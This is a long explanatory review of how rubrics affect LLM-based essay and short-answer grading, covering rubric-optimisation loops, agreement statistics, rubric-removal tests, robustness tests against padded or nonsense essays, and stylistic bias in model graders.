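| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
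|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Shortened official | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Harada and colleagues don't say which model produced these figures. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next-80B, and the table could show one of them or an average. It probably doesn't show the model that improved most, because that model gained 0.47 over the official rubric on ASAP, while the best refined rubric in the table is only 0.22 above the official one. Refinement helped four of the five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11.

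On ASAP, the rubric with the lowest initial QWK ended with the highest, although a lead of 0.02 on 179 essays could easily be chance. That rubric began as one line that didn't describe good writing, so whatever the final version contains must have come from the marked essays and from what the model already knew. The final version scored about the same as a rubric that experts had written and the loop had then revised, so QWK gives no reason to prefer either text.

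The small drop on TOEFL11, from 0.58 to 0.56, can happen even though the loop never accepts a rubric that does worse on the validation essays. There are only 100 validation essays, so some rewrites score better on them by luck, and that improvement does not carry over to new essays.

The TOEFL11 results also can't show whether a rubric correctly separates a 4 from a 5, because the grader scores from 1 to 5 and the program then merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 to match the published marks. If a rewrite swapped the descriptions of levels 4 and 5, QWK should stay the same.

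In the final version of their paper, Harada and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Next and added a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a third essay collection. The largest gain over a human-written rubric was 0.403. In most combinations of model and collection, the rubric that began with only a score scale matched or beat the expert rubric.

### More agreement from a change in severity

QWK can rise a great deal without any change in what the rubric rewards. Suppose human markers give 20 essays a 3, 60 essays a 4 and 20 essays a 5. A grader puts all 100 in exactly the right order but marks each one a point too low. The average squared gap is then 1. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the average squared gap would be the sum of their variances (0.4 each) plus the square of the difference between their means, which is 1. The constant in the QWK weights cancels, so

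$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.4 + 0.4 + 1} = 0.44$$

Adding an instruction to the rubric to score one point higher would raise the grader's QWK from 0.44 to 1, a larger gain than any in the table. This would be a real improvement, since students care whether they get a 3 or a 4, but it wouldn't change how well the rubric describes good writing.

The ASAP runs may have had other faults that a rewrite could fix in the same way. The official ASAP rubric includes a note that words such as PERSON and LOCATION stand in for names and should not be penalised. The one-line rubric has no such note, so it may have started out poorly partly because the grader treated the placeholders as mistakes. The paper prints only one scoring prompt, which gives the grader the role of a rater on an English exam for second-language learners, but American schoolchildren wrote the ASAP essays. If the ASAP runs used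 that prompt, a rewrite could have improved agreement by correcting for the wrong role.

### What the new rubrics contain

Harada and colleagues report that the refined rubrics add bold type for key evidence, a summary table, and rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Their analysis in the final version describes conditional gates and numerical thresholds that the human-written rubrics lack.

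The 2025 paper prints part of a rubric that GPT-4.1 developed for ASAP from the one-line start. Under this rubric, an essay earns a 5 instead of a 4 when it offers three or more reasons and develops most of them beyond a basic statement, "even if language is weak and the support isn't fully detailed". The official rubric instead describes the responses at each level. The lowest, for example, is an undeveloped response that offers very minimal support and may show no awareness of audience. GPT-4.1's summary table has columns for position, reasons, support, organisation and errors but not for audience, which may appear in the parts of the rubric that the paper leaves out.

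A writer could make an excellent persuasive case with two reasons, and a third could be padding. The number of reasons could still predict the human marks. The markers may have counted reasons themselves to get through a pile of essays quickly. Or they may have rewarded thorough development, and writers who develop their points also tend to have more of them. Or the better students may have learned the standard school essay with three supporting points. The rule would raise QWK in every case, and the loop can't distinguish between them.

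Other rules may work only for one essay question. For example, when students argue about whether schools should ban phones, the best essays may usually address the objection that parents need to reach their children in an emergency. The rule "Give a 5 if the essay discusses emergencies" would then be useful for scoring essays about phones. But it would be useless for essays about school uniforms, and it would penalise a strong writer who addressed a different objection to the phone ban.

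Some of the new text may suit only the model that wrote it. Bold type cannot be part of the construct, so if it helps, that is because of how a particular model processes its prompt. Harada and colleagues had each model grade with the rubric it had written, so we don't know whether one model's rubric would work for another. Tibon, Benn, Talmi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and note that it is still unclear whether findings about prompts from one model or institution transfer to another.

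On ASAP, the one-line rubric gained 0.31 on 179 essays that the loop had never used, so the new rules capture something that holds beyond the loop's sample. But those essays answered the same question as the 200 in the loop and were marked in the same exercise. A rule that reflected a marker's habit or a feature of the topic would therefore help on them just as much as a sound criterion would.

The gains were larger and more common on ASAP, which had one question, than on TOEFL11, which had eight. We would expect this if some of the new rules were specific to a question, but the evidence is weak because the collections also differ in their scales and markers. Harada and colleagues suggest that TOEFL11's coarse scale may have left the model fewer errors to work with. A better test would be to try the refined ASAP rubric on a new persuasive question with new markers.

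### Losing detail, and losing sound criteria

An earlier experiment on TOEFL11 showed that a rubric can be shortened considerably with little effect on agreement. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring using Large Language Models?*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score all 12,100 essays with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with no rubric, only an instruction to score from 0 to 5. The full rubric beat the summary by less than 0.01 in QWK for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and the difference was not significant for GPT-4o-mini. All three models did better with either rubric than with none.

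Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most with the experts when it had no rubric and least when it had the full one. The more detailed the rubric, the higher Gemini scored the essays and the further its scores moved from the experts'. Yet the experts had used the full rubric to produce their marks, so it should describe what those marks reward better than any other text. All four models are now old, and Yoshida warns that even other models in the same series might behave differently.

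Yoshida concludes that a short rubric may be enough for most automatic essay scoring, and notes that it saves effort and computation. But shortening the rubric removes the detail students could use to improve. In the full rubric, the language of a top essay shows "syntactic variety, appropriate word choice, and idiomaticity" and may contain minor errors. The summary reduces this to "excellent language use".

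An optimiser can also remove criteria that people rightly use. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) removed items one at a time from checklists for grading AI output and measured how the correlation with human evaluation changed. An item was "negative" if the correlation rose without it. Among checklists that lowered agreement overall, about 42 per cent of items were negative in one collection (3,847 of 9,157) and 41 per cent in another (599 of 1,472). Harada and colleagues describe negative items as valid for human evaluators but unhelpful to the model.

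The percentages exclude the checklists that helped, and an item with no real effect would still come out negative about half the time by chance, so this doesn't mean that two-fifths of all checklist items do harm. But one criterion that the grader applies badly is enough for the mechanism to operate.

In an invented example, human markers pass an essay if it is well organised and suits its audience. Of 100 essays, 60 are well organised, and 50 of those suit their audience, so 50 pass. A grader judges organisation perfectly but audience fit poorly. Among the well-organised essays, it recognises only 30 of the 50 that suit their audience and wrongly accepts 5 of the 10 that don't.

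| Criteria in the rubric | Good essays passed (of 50) | Organised essays that ignore their audience passed (of 10) | Agreements (of 100) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and audience | 30 | 5 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Organisation only | 50 | 10 | 90 | 0.80 |

Deleting the audience criterion raises kappa from 0.50 to 0.80, so a loop that optimizes only for agreement will delete it. The human marks are correct here, and the markers did consider audience. The shorter rubric is the better choice for anyone who needs scores from this grader now, but it describes the task incorrectly and would limit a stronger grader.

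### A rubric as an instruction

That example suggests a defence of the whole approach. A rubric in a prompt is an instruction to a machine, and it is a good one if it gets the machine to do what its owner wants. Few people expect the fitted weights of an older scoring engine to describe good writing, so it is hard to see why a rubric in a prompt should have to. Trained raters have already scored the essays, and the rubric only has to make the model reproduce their scores. If bold type or an odd-looking threshold helps with that, it belongs in the rubric.

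A further defence is that human markers learn a standard from sample essays and discussion as well as from the official rubric, which never fully described what they reward. If the ASAP markers did expect three reasons before they gave a 5, GPT-4.1's rubric describes their marking more accurately than the official one does, and the loop has found a rule that nobody had written down.

Many researchers work from this view, whether or not they argue for it. In *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) present a system called GradeOpt and treat improving grading guidelines as a problem of maximising accuracy. *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics for evaluating and training AI models, and assesses the rubrics by how well their scores align with expert judgments.

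On its own terms the defence is right. Suppose an examination board has 20,000 unmarked essays on one question and a few hundred that its markers have scored. It wants the remaining scores, it will use one model, and nobody will read the prompt. Agreement on a fresh sample of those essays is then the right test of the rubric. (The agreement also has to be high enough. At 0.48, the best ASAP figure in the table is far below the 0.70 that testing organisations commonly ask for.)

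Before students see the rewritten rubric, the number of reasons in an essay may be a fair sign of how well the writer thought about the question. Once they have seen it, anyone can add a third reason in a sentence or two, and the students who do so are no longer like those whose essays the loop used. The official rubric is less vulnerable to this because it requires persuasive support, and the easiest way to meet that requirement is to write persuasive support.

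A teacher might also use the rubric to tell a student with a 4 how to reach a 5. Following GPT-4.1's rule, the teacher would suggest adding another reason. That is good advice only if the markers were rewarding the reasons themselves. If they were rewarding how well reasons were developed, the student would do better to explain the two already in the essay. Both explanations predict the same scores, so the rule's QWK justifies using it for scoring but not for giving this advice.

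A school might also reuse the rubric for next year's question, or for a close reading of one poem. A description such as "well organised" still applies to those essays, but a minimum of three reasons may not.

One could keep two rubrics, a public one that states what the task is for and a tuned one given only to the grader. Students would then be marked under rules they have never seen, so someone would have to make sure the two rubrics are consistent. For the ASAP rubric, that means deciding whether an essay with weak language can deserve a 5. That decision can't be based on QWK, because the loop generated the rule to raise QWK.

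### Checks besides overall agreement

Two further methods, both built on GradeOpt, put some limits on what the optimiser can do. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* against showing a model a mixed batch of errors, because advice that tries to fix them all at once tends to become vague. Their program sorts the errors by type, such as answers that deserved a 0 but got a 1. The model diagnoses each common type separately, comparing it with examples of correctly graded answers. It then proposes a rule and must predict whether the rule would cause errors at other score levels.

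One item asks young children how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. An answer with one or two of the steps should get a 2, and an answer with none should get a 1 at most. At first the grader scored 24 answers as 1 when they deserved a 2, and kappa was 0.02. A new rule gave a 2 to any answer with at least one correct element, such as light travelling or entering the eyes. That cut the 24 errors to 4, but 9 answers that deserved a 1 now got a 2. A second rule excluded vague statements about "seeing", which reduced those 9 errors to 5, and kappa reached 0.55.

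Overall agreement would not have shown that the first rule had moved some errors to a different boundary. But the finer check still only compares the grader's scores with human marks. Some children believe that light travels from the eye to the object, and a grader could give that answer a 2 under the new rule because it mentions light travelling. The error counts would show this problem only if the sample contained such answers. The top of the scale also had little testing, since the grader needed four rounds of revision to give its first correct 3.

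A more encouraging example comes from a task that assessed how well teachers understand their pupils' mathematical thinking. The grader had been giving credit to teachers who wrote that a pupil had "some understanding" without saying what the pupil understood. The model identified this positive language as misleading and wrote a new rule that required specific evidence from the pupil's work. In this case, revising the rubric to match human scores also brought it closer to measuring teachers' understanding.

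Plain kappa, averaged over three collections of answers, was 0.22 with the expert-written rubric, 0.47 with GradeOpt and 0.56 with the new method. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Chu and colleagues note that teachers can read the optimised rules and check them against their own aims before use. That is an advantage over a scoring engine with no readable rules, but the study did not ask any teachers to make this check, and the program chooses its final rubric by kappa.

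In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) bring in a human expert. The model grades some answers and then generates questions about unclear parts of the rubric. The expert answers the questions that arose where the model's confidence was lowest, and another language model answers the rest. The program cannot change anything the original experts wrote, including the question, the key concepts and the scoring rubric. It can only add rules below that text, because changing it "could distort the intended scoring logic".

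In principle, this prevents the deletion in the audience example, because the audience criterion would have to stay in the rubric. An added rule could still give it little weight. The questions also add information that marks alone don't contain, since an expert can explain what a term in the rubric means.

The program tests each of the expert's answers on marked examples and keeps it only if it leads the grader to the human score. If the expert explained that a phrase deserves no credit, but the markers usually gave credit for it, the program would discard the explanation, even though it might be the most useful thing anyone could learn about the rubric or the marks. On six questions about mathematics teaching, with GPT-4o as the grader, the program's average kappa was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for GradeOpt. Each question had fewer than 50 test answers, so the difference is uncertain.

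In an older system, *Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024), people start by scoring a small sample of students' answers and explaining each score. A model then uses the scores and explanations to revise the rubric. The program chooses the sample to include high, middling and low answers in proportion. On one question from a university course on operating systems, the grader's average error fell from 4.51 points with the teaching assistants' detailed rubric to 4.05 with the revised one. On another, it fell only from 5.90 to 5.70. Mixtral derived its keyword rules from graded answers without such explanations.

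People can also rewrite the rubric themselves. *AI-Supported Grading and Rubric Refinement for Free Response Questions* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes computing courses in which instructors used cases where automatic and human grading disagreed to revise and clarify the rubric. Even experienced teachers found it hard to write criteria that were both specific and easy to interpret. The loop always treats a disagreement as a sign that the rubric is unclear, but an instructor who reads the disputed answer can also conclude that the rubric was right and the human mark was wrong.

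## Short-answer scorers tested with the rubric removed or replaced

In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) tested short-answer scorers with the rubric removed and with another rubric in its place. Their main aim was to build a fast scorer that works across different marking schemes, and they report these tests in an appendix.

The scorers in this study were first trained on thousands of marked answers, while Mixtral and the essay graders worked from a prompt that sometimes included a few marked examples. The models in the appendix are two small versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with about one billion and three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

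### Two scorers trained on marked answers

The first scorer is an ordinary classifier. The question, a sample solution, the student's answer and the rubric go in as one long text, and the language model turns it all into a vector, $z$. The classifier has a separate list of weights, $w_k$, for each score level $k$. It multiplies $z$ by each list and picks the level with the highest result:

$$\text{level} = \arg\max_k \; w_k \cdot z$$

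Training adjusts the weights, and the language model itself, until the chosen levels match the human marks. The weights for level 2 come to represent full marks through training on answers that received full marks. Nothing connects those weights to the rubric's description of level 2. The model can use the rubric if that helps, but it may learn all it needs from the marked answers.

The second scorer, RUSPAN, is Sun and colleagues' own design. It takes a vector $r_k$ from the end of each level's description and combines it with $z$, for example by joining the two end to end. A single list of weights, shared by all the levels, then turns each combination into a score:

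$$\text{level} = \arg\max_k \; w \cdot v(z, r_k)$$

Here $v$ is the combination, and Sun and colleagues tried four versions of it, including one that uses $r_k$ alone. Because the weights are the same for every level, two levels can get different scores only if their descriptions produce different vectors. Sharing the weights also lets one model handle both three-level and four-level questions. But the model could still ignore the wording of the descriptions, because it reads them in order and could learn that the last one is the top level.

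The study measures accuracy with macro-F1, reported here out of 100. This is the F1 used earlier for matching rules, but calculated on answers separately for each score level and then averaged, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

### The classifier with and without its rubric

These are the classifier's results. "New" questions are ones on which it had seen no marked answers.

| Test answers | 1B, with rubric | 1B, without | 3B, with rubric | 3B, without |
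|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTUDIO (university statistics), familiar questions | 85.4 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| SciEntsBank (school science), new questions | 66.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| SciEntsBank, new subject areas | 61.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Beetle (electronics), new questions | 66.2 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| ALICE-LP (German school science and maths), new questions | 60.9 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 64.2 |

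In seven of the ten comparisons, the classifier did as well or better without the rubric. The largest drop was 3.3 points, for the 3B model on new SciEntsBank questions. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The 1B model scored 85.4 on ISTUDIO both with the rubric and without one, so its score isn't evidence that the rubric was good or bad. A trained scorer's accuracy can be poor evidence of the quality of the rubric in its input.

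One possible explanation is that these rubrics were not much use. GPT-4o-mini wrote those for ISTUDIO, SciEntsBank and Beetle, and people wrote only ALICE-LP's. But *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with human-written rubrics. Its trained scorer, built on an older language model, matched the human marks on 86.6 per cent of ISTUDIO answers with the rubric and 85.4 per cent without it. On CLASSIFIES, a second set of statistics questions, the figures were 83.0 and 82.6 per cent.

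Trained classifiers can still benefit from rubric text when the rest of the input lacks information they need. The ALICE collection, described in *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026), has separate marks for how well an answer addresses the question (ALICE-LP), its use of particular scientific concepts, and skills such as reasoning from evidence. The researchers trained six classifiers with and without the question and rubric in the input, always including the sample solution. On new questions, adding the question and rubric changed performance by at most 1.4 points on marks for addressing the question. All six classifiers improved on skills, by between 1 and 9 points, and four improved by 10 points or more on concepts.

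In one item, students describe how the angle and shading of a solar panel affect the electricity it generates. A sample solution helps a scorer judge whether an answer is right, but it is little help with the concept mark for electrical energy, which requires the student to use voltage to make a statement about energy conversion. The scorer must either be given that rule in writing or infer it from marks on other questions.

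### Two rubrics for a question about guppies

Another item in ALICE-LP asks students which scientific questions occur to them about the colours and patterns of guppies, and adds that the questions should be testable. Sun and colleagues print the human rubric next to one that a language model generated. Both are paraphrased here:

| Level | Human-written rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No scientific question | Basic understanding, but no clear, testable questions |
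| 1 | One scientific question, referring to variation between individuals or sexes | Some testable questions, often less precise or deep, with some understanding of differences between males and females |
| 2 | At least two, referring to variation between individuals and sexes | Several precise, testable questions that show deep understanding of ideas such as sexual dimorphism, genetic variation and their effects on survival |

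The human rubric and the generated rubric can rank the same two students in opposite orders. Suppose one student writes, "Do males have more spots than females? Do two males from the same family have the same pattern?" This answer earns a 2 under the human rubric because it asks one question about the sexes and one about individuals. A grader following the generated rubric would probably give it a 1 because it contains little biology. A second student asks which genes produce orange spots, and whether spotted guppies survive longer than plain ones where there are predators. This answer gets a 1 under the human rubric because it doesn't address differences between the sexes, but there is a good case for giving it a 2 under the generated rubric.

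If the item is meant to show whether students can turn an observation into testable questions, the generated rubric also scores them on knowledge that the item does not require. This changes what the item measures, though nobody decided to change it. A teacher could still object that the human rubric is crude, because it scores two trivial questions above one excellent one.

The model that wrote the rubric was given the question, sample answers and up to ten marked student answers per level. Marked examples had led Mixtral to write keyword rules. Here they may have led the model to emphasize depth, because students who ask two good questions about guppies probably also tend to know more biology. Sun and colleagues observe that generated rubrics add interpretation that can shift emphasis away from the short distinctions the human markers used.

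The same thing can happen when a model only elaborates on criteria experts wrote. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, a language model added qualifiers and examples to the expert criteria, and agreement between automatic and human judgments fell by 15 to 20 per cent.

### Why new questions expose a poor rubric

Sun and colleagues then replaced the human rubrics with generated ones throughout two collections and measured RUSPAN's accuracy. They tested four versions of the scorer at two model sizes, which gives eight comparisons per collection.

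On ASAP-SAS, a set of short answers from American schools, the generated rubrics did slightly better in five comparisons and worse in three. They lost 0.2 points on average, and the difference exceeded one point in only one comparison. On ALICE-LP, the generated rubrics did worse in seven of the eight comparisons, losing 1.6 points on average and 3.9 at most.

The ASAP-SAS test set contains new answers to the same questions used in training. There are only ten questions and about 17,000 marked training answers, or roughly 1,700 per question. One question asks for four major steps in protein synthesis, and the level descriptions in RUSPAN's input are just "Four key elements", "Three key elements", "One or two key elements" and "Other", with no list of the elements. If a student wrongly writes that mRNA carries instructions to the mitochondria, the scorer has to learn from marked answers whether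 this still earns anything. Rewording the level descriptions can't harm the scoring much, because they contain so little of the standard.

Training can also correct for a misleading description. If the input during training includes the generated guppy rubric, along with hundreds of answers marked using the human rubric, the scorer can learn that answers containing two questions get the level described as "deep understanding". For a new question, the scorer has no marked answers and must rely on the description, the sample solution and whatever it learned from other questions. The ALICE-LP results come from 22 such questions, which were kept out of training.

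This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two collections also differ in language and subject, and the generated rubrics may be better on ASAP-SAS. For example, one ASAP-SAS item asks students to list the information they would need to repeat an acid-rain experiment. Both the human and generated rubrics base the score on how many pieces of information a student lists, whereas the generated guppy rubric omits the count. A cleaner test would compare human and generated rubrics on both familiar and new ALICE-LP questions, but the appendix covers only new ones.

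Where no human rubric was available, Sun and colleagues replaced the generated descriptions with bare labels such as "Incorrect", "Partially Correct" and "Correct". On new SciEntsBank questions and subject areas, the 3B version of RUSPAN lost 2.8 to 5.9 points in all eight comparisons. On the familiar ISTUDIO questions, two versions lost accuracy and two gained slightly. The wording of the rubric mattered most when the scorer had no marked answers to the question.

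### Graders that have only a prompt

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* seems to contradict the classifier results, because its graders agreed less without the rubric. These graders had not been trained on marked answers. Six inexpensive model configurations graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams, first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, and finally with neither.

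The study measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria and level descriptions made no measurable difference to reliability. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The graders also became worse at telling good answers from poor ones on some questions. They separated answers as well as before on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but the spread of scores shrank to about a third on questions that could only be checked against the official answer.

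Language models wrote all the answers and no human marker scored them, so the study shows that the scores were consistent, not that they were correct. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer to keep, so the finding that criteria are redundant comes mostly from questions with a fairly definite answer. For the guppy item, a grader could not tell from a sample answer containing two questions that one question earns half the credit.

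*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found similar inflation on real student work. In the study, 570 students took a computer vision exam marked out of 35, and two people marked every script. With the full prompt, a cheap Gemini model marked 1.78 points too low on average. Without the reference solution, it marked 3.30 points too high. Removing a breakdown of the scorable items made little difference, but the rubric itself stayed in the prompt.

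Wei and colleagues gave the same rubrics to both kinds of scorer. One ISTUDIO question asks how to decide whether a music student has a good ear, after the student has tried to identify a series of notes. An answer is correct if it names or paraphrases a suitable statistical test, and partially correct if it uses only the proportion of notes identified. GPT-4o-mini can't infer that boundary from the question. Including the rubric in its prompt improved its accuracy by about 10 per cent on ISTUDIO and 8 per cent on CLASSIFIES, compared with prompts that contained marked examples instead. The trained scorer had gained about one point or less from these rubrics.

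The rubrics for a third collection, drawn from ASAP-SAS, did not help GPT-4o-mini in the same way. Wei and colleagues reproduce one that gives full marks for fulfilling "all the requirements of the task" without specifying them.

The *ALICE* results show the same contrast on new questions. Adding rubric text barely changed the trained classifiers' marks for addressing the question, but it raised GPT-5-mini's macro-F1 from 43.3 to 64.0. Part of that rise is artificial, because the prompt without the rubric also left out the question, and a model can infer much of the question from the rubric.

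### Marks in training, or words in the prompt

These results are consistent with each other because the graders get their standards from different sources. A trained scorer can learn its standard from marked answers, in which case the rubric may add nothing, while a prompted grader depends on the prompt or its earlier training.

Wei and colleagues found direct evidence that a trained scorer learns the standard behind the marks it is trained on. A model trained on human marks agreed with the human markers on 86.7 per cent of ISTUDIO answers. When they trained it on the same kind of student answers but with marks from GPT-4o-mini, agreement with the human markers fell to 79.1 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's own 79.6 per cent.

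Habibullah and colleagues tested the same models before and after training. They added a short instruction to grade harshly, including never to give partial credit if the code did not run. The average error of one untrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, rose from 4.06 points to 23.81. They then trained five models on about 3,900 examples with human marks, after which no harsh instruction raised any model's average error by more than 0.32 points.

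That is good protection against a careless instruction, but it may also mean that a teacher who corrects a mistake in the prompt's rubric will see little change in the marks. Habibullah and colleagues did not test this. Training does not always have that effect. The first training stage in *EDIT*, described earlier, made a small grading model respond more reliably to changes in the mark scheme.

Prompted graders don't always rely on their rubrics either. In *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026), removing the detailed official criteria for IELTS, a widely used English test, raised QWK from 0.485 to 0.566. The prompt still contained example essays, and the model's original training data probably included the IELTS criteria, so the model had other sources for the standard. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), by contrast, replacing a detailed rubric for one set of school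 essays with a generic one lowered QWK from 0.638 to 0.561.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a more demanding test than removing the rubric. They reversed the meaning of criteria for judging AI health advice and kept the advice the same, so every verdict should have flipped. The judge, a small Qwen model from 2024, changed its verdict in only 16.8 per cent of cases for one model's advice and 32.2 per cent for another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them, but the researchers checked them by hand.

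More recent models seem to follow a rubric much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three current Claude models judge AI-written security reports against checklists. A report passed only if it satisfied every check. The main judge passed 96 to 98 per cent of the correct reports when a person had written the checks, but only 2 to 8 per cent when a model had generated them. The other two judges gave similar results. Most of the checks that made correct reports fail required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

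Both checklists caught every flawed report, so a test set of mostly flawed reports would have shown little difference between them. Removing the checklist would have changed the judges' verdicts a great deal, because they were following the generated checks closely. A removal test can therefore show that a grader uses its rubric even when the rubric is wrong, as it was here.

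## Scores tested against padding, writing style and polished form

Removing or reversing a rubric tests whether the grader responds to it. A perturbation test changes the answer instead. In a teamwork assessment, adding spelling mistakes to an answer should not change its score, but pairing the answer with a different question should lower it.

### Essay engines that rewarded length and nonsense

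In 2001, researchers at ETS invited experts to write essays that would trick its scoring engine, e-rater, into giving them higher or lower scores than they deserved. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that raising the score was easier, and that repeating the same paragraphs was enough to do it. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions detect such repetition and send the essay to a human marker.

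In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three students wrote BABEL, a program that generates nonsense full of rare words. One of its sentences reads, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. Sixteen received the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

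E-rater measured features such as grammar errors, word rarity and length, and the number and length of paragraphs, then combined them using weights that ETS had fitted to human scores. Good essays tend to have developed paragraphs and a wide vocabulary, so the method worked on ordinary essays. Perelman compares such features to shelves of books in a house, which suggest that the owner is well read, although anyone can buy them.

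ETS responded with a detector that separated BABEL essays from real ones perfectly and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real tests. The detector did not change the scoring features that had given nonsense essays high scores. Perelman objects that nobody could run BABEL in an exam, but students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) tested a newer essay scorer based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and found that duplicating text still fooled it.

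### Padding and spelling in a test of personal skills

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, had better results with a system that uses GPT-5 models to score a situational judgement test, which describes difficult situations and asks students how they would respond. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about a strict schedule, and students explain how the pair could have worked better with the group. The test has 30 questions and mainly provides feedback during a course.

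In Walsh and Ivan's system, a language model first identifies signs of the relevant skill in an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression then weights these features to produce a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system with 26,571 answers marked by trained people, and report that it performed about as well as those markers. E-rater also combined features in a regression, so the important difference between the two systems is which features they use. Padding an answer increases its paragraph count, but need not affect a judgement about whether the answer suggests a compromise.

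For the perturbation tests, they selected 545 answers from 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the whole range of scores. They altered each answer in several ways and scored it again. The table gives the effect size as Cohen's d, which here is the change in the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change to the answer | Mean score | Effect size |
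|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten at third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
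| Rewritten at first-year university level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer but had almost no effect on the mean score. Repeating the whole answer lowered the mean score, but Walsh and Ivan report that repetition had raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6 in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. Spelling errors had little effect on scores until the text was barely legible.

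These results would mean little on their own, because a system that gave every answer a 3 would also ignore padding and spelling. Scores should also fall when answers are off-topic. They did, but even when the question was about a different skill, 65 per cent of the answers still scored above the minimum.

Style still had some influence. Mean scores tended to rise with reading level, with a difference of 0.33 points between the simplest and most complex versions. The simplest versions were also shorter, averaging 42 words instead of 54, so they may have lost some content.

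The stock sentence added 0.17 points. It also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one system and one such sentence, and a coached student might memorise several. Both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test.

Ignoring spelling is right for this test but would be a serious fault in a test of written English. It could also lower agreement with human marks. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors.

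### Penalties for informal and non-native phrasing

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found that style had a much larger effect on essay scores. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three new versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal algebra answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

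Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the originals and the rewritten versions from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language. They penalised all three in essays:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
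| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 penalties was statistically significant: Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

Jadhav and colleagues report an effect size of 4.25 for the largest penalty. They divide the average penalty by the standard deviation of the penalties, not of the scores, so this figure isn't comparable with Walsh and Ivan's. It is so high because nearly every informal essay lost about two points.

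The models agreed poorly with the human marks, with correlations of 0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. This doesn't undermine the measured penalties, because they come from comparing a model's scores for two versions of the same answer. But a drop from 9 to 7 makes a grade less accurate only if the 9 was about right, and with agreement this low, we can have little confidence that it was. A school that checked agreement would probably reject both graders before it considered how they treat style. The experiment can't show whether a grader good enough to use would impose the same penalties.

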